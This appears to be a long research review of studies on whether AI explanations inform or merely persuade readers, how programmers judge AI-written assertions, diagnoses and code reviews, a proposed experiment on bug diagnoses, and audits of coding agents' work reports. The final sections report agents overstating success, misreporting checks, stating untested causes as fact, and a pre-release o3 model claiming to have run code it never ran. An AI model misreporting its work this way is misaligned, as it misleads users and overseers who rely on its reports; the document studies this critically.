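The study has 168 judgements of wrong responses, but they cover only seven wrong items, two or three in each length group. Each item came in only one length, so an obvious mistake in one medium-length item could alone produce much of the pattern. Recruiting more people would not fix this. The same items would have to appear at several lengths, as they did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, and Friedman and colleagues recommend controlling length that way in future. Their statistical model also allowed for some questions being harder than others, but not for some people being better judges.

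The wrong responses were also unusual because the researchers had changed the final conclusion but not the reasoning, so each one contradicted its own explanation. One participant noticed that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A wrong diagnosis of a bug normally agrees with its explanation, so a reader can't catch it by looking for a contradiction.

The two studies may not disagree about length. The median response here was 70 words, so "medium" was about as long as the PaLM2 explanations that Steyvers and colleagues called long.

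### Do explanations persuade without informing?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, varied whether participants saw an explanation and what type they saw. They wanted readers who could follow an argument but not check the answer, so they recruited high-school graduates to judge answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

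Each of the five conditions had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the text R1 produced while working on the problem, and a third saw a summary of that trace by another model. The fourth group read a one-sided explanation, which a different model wrote afterwards to argue that the answer was correct. The fifth read a two-sided explanation, which argued both for and against the answer.

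Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. The paper reports what share of the correct answers people accepted, and what share of the accepted answers were correct. Since half of all answers were wrong, we can use these figures to calculate the share of wrong answers people accepted.

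| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 47% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 44% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points | 44% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 42% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 41% |

The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 5 points, the harm Palod and colleagues were looking for, but it raised acceptance of correct answers by about 14. People were therefore better at telling correct answers from wrong ones with the explanation than without it. They did this as well with the reasoning trace as with the two-sided explanation.

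"False trust" is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Although it is used to measure the harm explanations do, it is highest when people see no explanation. People who saw only the answer could barely tell right from wrong, so nearly half the answers they accepted were wrong, about the same as if they had accepted answers at random. Given 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, they would accept 114, including 53 wrong ones. People who saw one-sided explanations would accept 133, including 58 wrong ones, which is more wrong answers but a smaller share of those accepted. The share matters to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer they have already accepted, while the number of wrong answers accepted matters to a company counting faulty repairs.

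With the two-sided explanation, people accepted 57% of answers overall, the same share as with no explanation, but they accepted more of the correct answers and fewer of the wrong ones. The argument against an answer seems to have offset the general tendency towards agreement. Palod and colleagues say that no other condition raised acceptance of correct answers while lowering acceptance of wrong ones, but the summary of the trace also did this, by smaller margins.

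Whether the two-sided explanation is the best choice depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose 80 of every 100 answers are correct and people accept them at the same rates as in this study. People would then make 68 right decisions with one-sided explanations, 65 with two-sided explanations and 58 with bare answers. They would still accept fewer wrong answers with two-sided explanations, about 9 instead of 12.

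All of these differences are uncertain because each condition has only about 100 judgements of correct answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% margin of error on a difference in discrimination between two conditions would be about ±19 points. The one-sided explanation beat the bare answer by 9 points and the two-sided explanation beat it by 13, so chance could account for either result. The study does not show that explanations inform people, but it gives no good reason to think that they only persuade.

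Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written after the fact, but for only 57% of the reasoning traces, which came from the model that produced the answer. An explanation can therefore seem to describe how the AI reached its answer even when the model that wrote the explanation had no part in producing that answer.

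When participants found a trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace served as a warning. Users lose that warning when the model writes a tidy justification after reaching its answer.

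### An alarming result and its revision

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with probabilities. University students and graduates in science and engineering solved visual puzzles by choosing the panel that completes a pattern. The AI's suggested answer was right for six puzzles in ten. One group of 20 also read an AI-written explanation, while another group of 20 saw the AI's probability for each option.

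When the AI was wrong, people given explanations found the right answer in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%), while people given probabilities found it in 30 of 80 (37.5%). The first version of the paper concluded that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from model errors".

Cohen and colleagues later revised the paper, retitled it (the new title begins "Supporting Calibrated Reliance"), and dropped the claim of a paradox. The percentages are the same, but comparing error recovery across the four groups with AI help now gives p = .055. If the type of help made no difference, differences at least this large would occur about one time in eighteen, just missing the usual threshold of one in twenty. The first version reported p < .001, but that test also included people with no AI help and an automated policy that the researchers computed from the probability group's answers.

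The main problem, more than the p-value, is that the two groups saw suggestions from different AI systems on different sets of puzzles, according to the revised appendix. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for this kind of puzzle. People may have caught more of DCNet's errors because those errors were easier to see. The probabilities were also DCNet's raw outputs, which nobody had adjusted to match how often it was right.

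The same paper reports the opposite result for logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The 80 participants, split into four groups, worked with an AI that was again right 60% of the time.

| Help on LSAT questions | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
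| With AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the AI-written explanations helped people use correct answers and recover from wrong ones. One reason may be that an LSAT argument is text, so readers can compare the explanation with the passage, whereas they have to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. The researchers also prompted ChatGPT-5 to write a sentence or two on every answer option, so readers had material on the alternatives too. Cohen and colleagues point out that the task, model, explanations and probabilities all changed between the two studies, so they can't identify the cause. Their revised conclusion is that no single kind of support was consistently best.

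Another of their experiments is closer to a case where trust rises while accuracy stays the same. Twenty-seven students first answered each visual puzzle alone. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, and again after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heat map of the image.

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
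| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy without raising their confidence. The explanation then made them slightly more confident but no more accurate. Some of that added confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, since the experiment had no group that took another look without an explanation.

### Persuasive wording and deliberate deception

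An explanation can also become more persuasive without becoming longer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All four groups saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three of them also read an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Average word counts were similar across the three styles. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

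Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, but accuracy did not detectably change. People followed the AI slightly more often when they had explanations, whether it was right or wrong. In a later exploratory analysis, the more persuasive explanations seemed to make people worse at telling correct predictions from wrong ones, though this is weaker evidence than the planned tests. The extreme style also included exaggerated and manipulative language that an AI assistant would rarely use in a bug report.

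In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied explanations written to mislead. Each of 205 participants saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and a language model had written explanations to defend them. The researchers varied the style of reasoning, kind of evidence, tone and layout in 126 combinations. They had already discarded the least convincing explanations, as an attacker might.

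The study's main finding is that people trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones, with average ratings of 4.53 and 4.59, but these averages cover only the cases in which participants said their trust came from the explanation, about 65% of the total. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would probably have said they relied on their own knowledge, so the comparison would leave that case out. Among people who relied on their own knowledge, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones. Across all cases, correct answers scored about 0.37 points higher. Wrong answers still averaged above the midpoint of the scale, even though three in four answers in the study were wrong.

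Question difficulty mattered more. On easy questions, trust in wrong answers averaged 3.69, against 4.98 for correct ones. On hard questions, trust in wrong answers averaged 4.73, slightly more than in correct ones. People also trusted wrong answers more than correct ones in medicine and business, but clearly less in mathematics, history and law. Misleading explanations thus worked best where readers were least able to check them. Every participant saw an explanation with every answer, so we can't tell from this study how much people would have trusted the wrong answers without one.

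Explanations that used citations and statistics in a neutral tone kept trust highest. Flattery and expressions of sympathy generally did worse than plain, impersonal language. One sample explanation recommended an investment by citing a named article in a finance journal, a detail readers would expect from someone who had looked the matter up. The exact ranking of the 126 combinations deserves less weight, since the highest and lowest of so many averages are partly due to chance. Equations and proofs, for example, appear in five of the ten combinations that best sustained trust in wrong answers and in all ten of those that did worst.

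### Length has been tested more than specificity

There is fairly good evidence that longer explanations can raise trust when accuracy stays the same. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised confidence in AI answers without helping people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and Goldberg and colleagues showed that padding alone can make a text seem better supported. Both studies used random assignment and showed the same item at different lengths. A longer explanation may also contain something the reader can use, as the LSAT result suggests, so these studies don't show that length always misleads.

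No comparable study has tested specificity. The citations and statistics in the experiment by Fan and colleagues come closest, but those explanations could be anywhere from about 75 to 200 words, and the ones with citations may have been longer. A proper test would compare diagnoses of equal length, some attributing the bug to "line 42 of the date function" and others to "the part of the program that handles dates". Half of each kind would be wrong, and the researchers would count how many correct diagnoses and how many wrong ones people accepted.

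The result would depend heavily on what readers could look up. Steyvers and colleagues told participants in the trivia experiment not to search for answers, and Palod and colleagues deliberately recruited people who could not verify the solutions. Those participants could judge a precise claim only by how convincing it sounded. A programmer reading an explanation that cites line 42 can open the file to check it, and may find that the line is a comment.

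## How well do programmers judge explanations of code?

Programmers are better placed than most readers to judge an explanation of code because they can read the code and often run it, but they still miss many errors. In the two studies that measured this, programmers failed to notice 39% of wrong answers to coding questions and 51% of wrong assertions about what a function does.

### ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions

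In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) compared answers from the free version of ChatGPT to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with the human answers accepted on the site. About a third of the questions asked for help with a bug. The researchers found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers overall and 55% of its debugging answers, where it often changed the wrong part of the code. They classed 77% of its answers as verbose, but only 60% of the debugging ones. In a separate sample of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT used 24% more causal words, such as "because", and 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", than human writers did.

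The error rate was measured on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so it doesn't show how often today's assistants are wrong. The readers' behaviour may have changed less. Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, rated ChatGPT's answers alongside human answers to some of eight questions. Five of ChatGPT's eight answers contained errors. Participants had 20 minutes and could run code or search the web, but could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. All of them tested code from at least one answer, yet they missed the errors 39% of the time.

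Asked why they had missed errors, seven participants mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its comprehensive, readable solutions. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, although familiarity with the topic was not significantly related to missing an error.

These reasons are weak evidence that length misled anyone. People can be wrong about what persuaded them, and each question had only one ChatGPT answer, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effects of tone, layout and mistakes. Participants also preferred the human answer about two thirds of the time and rated human answers as more correct, with an average of 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Kabir and colleagues don't report how often participants doubted a correct answer, so we can't calculate discrimination.

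### Right and wrong assertions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, controlled both the correctness of what programmers judged and the quality of the explanation. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The researchers used assertions that language models had written about the return values of 26 short Python functions. Each function had one correct and one incorrect assertion. An assertion counted as correct if it never raised an error when the function worked correctly.

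The study had 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, and each judged up to ten assertions. For each one, they saw a function, a description of what it should do and the assertion, sometimes with a comment explaining the assertion. They then decided whether the assertion correctly described the function's behaviour, assuming the function itself was right.

One function, `common`, takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it returns [1]. This passes the correct assertion, which requires the result to be sorted, have no repeats, and contain only elements that are in both lists.

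The incorrect assertion builds its own answer by keeping each element of the first list that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result. It then compares this answer with the result. The first list contains two 1s, and both qualify because the result contains a single 1. The assertion therefore builds [1, 1], finds that it differs from [1] and raises an error, although the function was right. The assertion counts repeats in the result instead of the first list, although the phrase "exactly once" looks as if it deals with repeats. When participants saw the correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct. Only 10% recognised the incorrect one as incorrect, which was the widest such gap for any of the functions.

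Across all 26 functions, participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, a significant difference (p < 0.001). They therefore accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions, so their discrimination, the gap between the two acceptance rates, was 23 points. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. The researchers found no evidence that experience or skill in Python made people more accurate.

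Participants spent an average of 123 seconds on a wrong assertion when they correctly rejected it and 97 seconds when they accepted it. When the assertion was correct, they took about the same time whether they judged it correctly or not.

Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten more developers to think aloud as they judged five assertions each. These developers often matched the parts of an assertion one by one against the description of the function. This works well when the assertion omits a requirement, but the faulty assertion for `common` has a part that seems to match each requirement. Working through an input on which the assertion fails would expose the fault. Participants did this in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. They could therefore miss a fault in an assertion that looked right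 at first.

Similarly, a reader can match each part of the diagnosis of the missing day to the code without considering whether the report calls that function.

### Comments that said too little

Kaufman and colleagues' experiment used four kinds of comments, all describing the assertion rather than the function. A fifth group of assertions had no comments. The comments for the correct assertion about `common` were as follows.

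| Comment | Relation to the assertion | What it told the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | States the same conditions | Elements are in both lists, sorted and unique |
| Over-specified | Adds a condition | As above, and each element appears exactly once in both lists |
| Under-specified | Leaves a condition out | Elements are in both lists and sorted |
| Incorrect | Adds one condition and leaves out others | The result contains every shared element |

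Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that comments would help, depending on their quality. Neither comments overall nor exact comments significantly improved accuracy. Participants took about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment than with none, but they judged the assertion no more accurately.

Only the comments that left out a condition did harm. Participants who read them were significantly less accurate than those who read exact comments (p = 0.037) and significantly more confident than those who had no comment (4.25 against 3.99, p = 0.005). They were also less accurate than participants who had no comment (54.3% against 62.7%), but Kaufman and colleagues describe that gap as only anecdotal. With roughly 144 judgements per experimental condition, the margin of error on the difference is about ±11 points even if every judgement is independent, so the gap could easily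 be due to chance.

The two significant results therefore use different baselines. Comments that left out a condition made readers less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than no comments did. The study does not establish that these comments made readers less accurate than having no comment. The accuracy result also would not survive an adjustment for multiple comparisons, which the researchers did not make. Multiplying its p-value of 0.037 by three, for the three kinds of flawed comment, gives 0.11. The confidence result would remain significant after a similar adjustment for four kinds of comment, with a p-value of 0.02.

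Kaufman and colleagues report no such loss of accuracy for comments that added a false condition, which suggests that excess detail is not the main danger. The incomplete comments gave readers less to compare and apparently left them feeling that they understood the assertion.

A bug diagnosis can fail in the same way. "Line 42 excludes the upper bound, so the report loses its last day" depends on which end date the report passes in, but leaves that condition out. If a longer diagnosis included it, the programmer would know what to look up. Asking an assistant for short diagnoses could remove the part most worth checking.

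These were single functions with assertions of a line or two, and the comments restated code already on the screen. A diagnosis of a bug in a large program usually covers code the reader has not seen.

### Explanations that people liked

Two other experiments measured what programmers thought of explanations as well as what they did with them. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine proposed changes to a collection of Python programs. GPT-4o recommended a decision on each change. For three of the changes, participants saw only the recommendation. For three more, they also saw a list of review comments, averaging 320 words. For the other three, they saw the comments and a second layer of explanation, averaging 473 words, which appeared when they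 hovered over highlighted code.

| | Recommendation only | With comments | With comments and inline explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that matched the AI's | 67% | 89% | 77% |
| Average time per change | 164 s | 148 s | 166 s |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the largest difference in each of the first two rows was significant. People trusted the fullest explanations more than the bare recommendation, and they agreed with the AI more often with comments than with the bare recommendation. The drop in agreement from 89% to 77% could be due to chance (corrected p = 0.063). Times did not differ significantly.

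Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail raises trust but also gives programmers more to object to. Participants expressed doubts about the AI's reasoning only when they had the fullest explanations. One wrote that the argument seemed plausible but contradicted the recommendation. Such scrutiny would be valuable if the AI were wrong, but in this study its recommendation always matched the project's decision. Disagreeing with it could only lower a participant's score, and the study didn't test whether any of the formats would help people catch a bad recommendation.

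Participants also spent only 19 seconds longer on average than with the comments alone, although the extra 473 words would take two minutes to read at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. They probably left much of the text unread, or else spent less time on the code. A programming error made some changes more likely to appear with certain formats, so the changes themselves may account for part of the difference between formats.

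*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 review comments that AI agents had written on real Python projects. Developers were less likely to act on long and complex comments, and most likely to act when a comment included suggested code. However, long comments may raise harder problems, and developers may act on comments that are wrong.

In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) studied error messages, the first explanation most programmers see when a program crashes. They gave each of 103 people one of four short Python programs to repair, with either Python's own message or a rewrite by a small language model. The rewrites were either brief and practical or longer, with an explanation of the likely misconception. Participants had three attempts to produce a repair that passed hidden tests.

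Participants found that the brief rewrites used simpler words and took less mental effort than the original messages, and they preferred the tone of both the brief and longer rewrites to that of the originals. More skilled participants found the longer rewrites wordy. The researchers found no statistically reliable improvement in debugging and conclude that a message people find clearer will not necessarily help them repair the program.

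The study was too small to distinguish a useful improvement from none. Its published percentages imply that 21 of 35 people (60%) repaired the program with the standard message, 25 of 35 (71%) with the brief rewrite and 24 of 33 (73%) with the longer one. The repair rate for the two rewrites combined was 12 points higher than for the standard message, with a margin of error of about ±19 points.

For one of the four programs, Python's own message pointed to the wrong line, and only three of the nine people who saw it repaired the program. The rewrites identified the right line, and 11 of the 17 people who saw them succeeded. These numbers are tiny, but whether an explanation points to the right line could plausibly matter more than whether it is pleasant to read.

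### Confidence and checking

Programmers might still be safe if their confidence depended on how thoroughly they had checked. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) looked for this link in a summer 2025 survey of 527 researchers who write code, most of them at American universities. Each researcher described one task they had given an AI tool and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable, then rated their confidence in that judgement from 1 to 5. The team could classify 506 of these accounts.

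People mentioned running the code in 53% of the accounts and reading it in 19%. They mentioned automated tests in only 3% and asking another person to review the code in 2%. The checks people reported did not predict their confidence (p = 0.17), and neither did the number of checks. People tended to be more confident when they thought the tool was more capable (a correlation of 0.33) and when they thought they were more capable of doing the task alone (0.30).

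The answers include only what people chose to write down, so someone who wrote "I tested it" might have spent a minute or an afternoon on it. The survey also didn't record whether the code was right, so we can't say that anyone's confidence was misplaced. But a reviewer who hears that a colleague is confident in an AI's answer learns little about how the colleague checked it.

Debugging seems to be a weak spot. In 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, researchers mentioned only running the code, a larger share than for any other common task. Researchers describing debugging were also somewhat less confident in their judgement, averaging 3.86 compared with 4.19 for other tasks, so they may have recognised the difficulty.

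Programmers who rerun the program can also miss bugs that the fix introduces elsewhere. In the invented case, changing line 42 to include the upper bound could bring back 31 March. But any other report that already passes the first day of the next month as its upper bound would then count one day too many. A programmer who reran only the March report would not notice this error.

### What the studies varied

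Only one experiment so far has given programmers AI explanations of specific bugs and counted their right and wrong decisions. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) tested AutoSD, a system that proposes a cause for a bug, tests it in a debugger and shows the reader the result. Twenty students and professionals each judged six proposed repairs, two of them wrong, and saw the explanation for three of the six. Participants were more accurate with the explanation on seven of the 12 bugs and less accurate on two. On one of those two, the people who judged wrongly had accepted the explanation without much scrutiny. Each bug had only about five judgements with the explanation and five without, so these counts are only suggestive.

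Participants either saw AutoSD's explanation or saw none, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the debugger's results from the benefit of having any explanation. More than 90% of the students said the results increased their trust, but nobody saw the same explanation without those results.

In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025), developers rated AI explanations of why automated builds and tests had failed, and 81% agreed at least partly that they were confident in the diagnosis. That figure can't show whether they would have been less confident in a wrong diagnosis.

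| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Were some AI answers wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | ChatGPT or human answer | Ratings, preferences, errors missed | Yes |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Correctness of the assertion, kind of comment | Accuracy, confidence, time | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | Amount and format of explanation | Trust, agreement, time | No |
| Moraru and colleagues | Style of error message | Successful repairs, time, ratings | Not varied |
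| O'Brien and colleagues | Nothing, as it was a survey | Reported checks, confidence | Not recorded |
| The AutoSD study | Explanation or none | Accuracy, time, ratings | Yes |

None of these studies separately varied the length of a bug diagnosis, its correctness and the checking behind it, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Steyvers and colleagues varied length separately from correctness, but with general-knowledge answers and readers who were not programmers. Gao and colleagues propose pairing each of three levels of explanation with both correct and flawed recommendations, which would separate level of explanation from correctness but would not vary the checking.

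### An experiment on bug diagnoses

An experiment could fill the gap by showing programmers a failing program and an assistant's diagnosis, then asking whether they would base a fix on that diagnosis. The diagnosis would vary in three ways, with two options for each, making eight versions per bug.

| | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 60 words | About 180 words, with no additional claims |
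| Correctness | Gives the real cause | Gives a plausible cause that is not the real one |
| Checking | The assistant only read the code | The assistant also ran the program and reports what it saw |

Every version would name a file, a line and a mechanism. The long versions would also restate the mechanism and describe what the code is for, so they would be longer without being more specific.

Reporting an observation should not add length either. A diagnosis of the missing day could report what happened ("When I ran the March report, line 42 rejected the sales of the 31st") or predict it ("In the March report, line 42 would reject the sales of the 31st") in almost the same number of words.

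Wrong diagnoses that report a real observation are harder to write, because a good test usually exposes a wrong idea. They would have to resemble the nightly copy case, where the assistant really sees line 42 reject the 31st but the shop loses that day earlier. Such cases are probably uncommon in real work, so the experiment could show how readers respond to them but not how often they occur.

The bugs could come from BugsInPy, a collection of real bugs in Python projects that the AutoSD researchers also used. Current models could supply the wrong diagnoses. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes a way to find candidates by repeatedly questioning a model about its own explanation and looking for contradictions. Researchers would then confirm that each diagnosis was wrong by making the repair it implies and checking that the failing test still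 fails. Independent programmers could list the claims in the long and short versions to make sure that they differed only in length. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) would be a useful model for judging the explanations' quality, since it scored AI explanations of real bugs on six criteria and compared the scores with human ratings.

Participants would be able to open every file and run the program, as they could at work, and would earn a bonus for each correct decision. The researchers would record which files they opened and whether they ran anything. After each decision, participants would rate their confidence and estimate the likelihood that the assistant had run the program. If, among diagnoses based only on reading the code, participants gave higher estimates for longer ones, they would be wrongly taking length as a sign that the assistant had checked its diagnosis.

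The main outcome would be how well programmers tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones when the diagnoses are long, minus how well they do so when the diagnoses are short. The researchers would also report separately how often programmers accept wrong diagnoses.

For a rough sample size, assume that programmers accept 74% of correct diagnoses and 51% of wrong ones, as they did with Kaufman and colleagues' assertions. Assume also that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in discrimination at the usual 5% significance level. The change depends on four acceptance rates, for correct and wrong diagnoses at each length. If each rate rests on n independent judgements, the standard error of the change is approximately

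√( 2 × (0.74 × 0.26 + 0.51 × 0.49) / n ) = √( 0.885 / n )

For 80% power, the change has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, so the standard error can be no more than 3.6 points. This requires about 690 judgements for each rate, or 2,800 in total. But judgements by the same person or about the same bug are not independent. Adding a third to allow for this gives about 3,700 judgements, or around 470 programmers judging eight diagnoses each. With 40 bugs, each of the 320 diagnoses would have about 12 readers.

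The allowance of a third is a guess that a pilot study should replace. If the effect of length varied a lot from bug to bug, adding bugs would help more than adding people. The same sample could detect a change of about 7 or 8 points in how often programmers accept wrong diagnoses. It would take four times as many judgements to detect a 5-point change in discrimination, or to find out whether a reported observation changes the effect of length by 10 points. By the same calculation, an experiment with about 720 judgements, roughly the number Kaufman and colleagues had, could reliably detect only a change of around 20 points.

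Another condition could use reports that falsely claim the program was run. The AutoSD study already includes some material like this, in which the model made up the debugger's output for comparison with real runs.

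## How often do coding agents report more than they established?

Several groups have compared what coding agents reported with what the agents did. The study by Yang and colleagues is the closest to everyday work because it used logs of real sessions.

### Two samples from the same logs

Both of their samples come from SWE-chat. They used one to sort unfaithful claims into types, and the other to estimate how common such claims are.

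To study the types, they began with 1,221 passages that earlier researchers had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a case only if a user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. They couldn't tell from the logs what had happened in 56 of these, so they classified the other 339. Two of the researchers labelled the claims independently and agreed fairly well (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Because the sample includes only disputed claims, it can't be used to estimate how often agents make such claims. It also leaves out errors that the user missed or the agent never admitted.

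To estimate frequency, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one work report from each session that had one. They dropped reports that were out of scope or hard to place, which left 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and a second checked the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or it clearly went beyond them, but not merely because it hadn't been tested.

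They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%), with a margin of sampling error of about 4.5 points. Of those 162, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more. The researchers also published accuracy figures for an automated detector they tested on the same labels, and from those figures we estimate that about 484 of 2,356 claims, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful.

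The researchers could not settle every claim, because they could not rerun the original programs and the logs sometimes lacked the necessary code or output. They included reports with unresolved claims in the total but did not count them as unfaithful, so the rate may be too low. The second researcher checked the existing labels instead of labeling from scratch, so some of the first researcher's mistakes may remain. The sessions come from public repositories, and the rate may differ for company projects.

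### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

| Category | Claims, of 339 | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | Claimed that more was finished or working than the records establish |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Misdescribed a measurement, an action or the result of a check |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Stated an unestablished cause as fact, or gave a wrong technical rule |
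| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Credited real work or a real result to the wrong source, object or version |

The numbers add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to two categories.

In one case, an agent overstated its success in fixing a plugin that hung at startup. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested its startup routine separately, using a mock client in place of the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The user tried it immediately, and it still hung.

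One agent misreported what it observed when it ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting problems. It filtered the output to lines containing "Checked," which left a line with the number of files and a note that Biome had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean," but that line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

An agent can cite real evidence but attribute it to the wrong thing. After pushing a fix, one agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed for an older version of the program, and the new build had not started.

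### The silent audio player

In 25 of the 339 claims, the agent presented a cause as established although no observation had isolated it. These claims are the most similar to bug diagnoses.

One of them concerned a desktop app that played no sound. The app's code passed audio through components that adjusted its volume, then into a "media-stream destination", which turned it into a stream for the app's player. The agent delegated part of the investigation, and the resulting assessment suggested that the stream might not be receiving any audio. In the final report, the agent wrote that the function creating the destination "produces a stream that doesn't carry audio data", and that the result was complete silence with no errors.

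A break anywhere in that chain could produce silence. The agent wrote a replacement that compiled, but this showed only that the new code was valid. Later, the app played sound when the audio bypassed the whole chain, but this didn't show which part of the chain had failed. Measuring the signal just before the destination, and again in the stream the destination produced, would have helped show whether the audio was disappearing there.

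The assessment and the final report were about equally specific, since both attributed the same failure to the same component. Only the word "might" in the assessment showed that the idea was untested, and the agent dropped it from the final report. The claim that the last release caused the missing day is also an untested idea stated as fact.

Unsupported causes may be more common than 25 in 339. The sample includes only claims that users disputed, and users have little reason to dispute an explanation when the repair works. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on users' challenges may distort the sizes of the categories.

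The other 17 faulty explanations gave wrong rules about how a tool behaves. For example, an agent explained a missing "done" message by saying that the tool never prints it in a trial run. The user then produced a trial run that contained the message, which disproved the rule but left the original missing message unexplained.

### Real work and invented work

The agents in these cases had usually done some real work. One was repairing a program whose database tables were missing. It added calls to create them and reported that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. But the routine it called discarded every block of database commands, because each began with a comment. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated had not changed.

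Yang and colleagues do not count how many claims accompanied real edits or passing tests, but the sizes of their categories suggest that agents seldom invented actions or test results. Such inventions would normally be classed as misreported observations, which make up 13% of the claims and also include miscounts and misread output, such as Biome's. Most of the reports gave a true account of an edit or a test and then drew a conclusion it did not support.

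Models have also claimed to do work they never did. In *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce described conversations with an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. Asked for a large prime number, the model said it had generated and tested one in Python. When the user objected that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error. It also claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

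That model is long out of date, and developers' later figures are hard to compare with the audits of work reports. In its system card for o3, OpenAI wrote that the model made more claims overall, and therefore more accurate and more hallucinated ones, but this was on a question-answering test. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that the share of deceptive responses in typical ChatGPT conversations had fallen from 4.8% with o3 to 2.1%. In a later addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card gave barely any detail about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

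### What it took to sort out a false claim

Yang and colleagues followed 286 disputed cases from the first report to the last activity that dealt with the problem.

| | Mean | Median | Highest tenth of cases, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further turns by the user | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent's tool calls | 35 | 19 | 86 |
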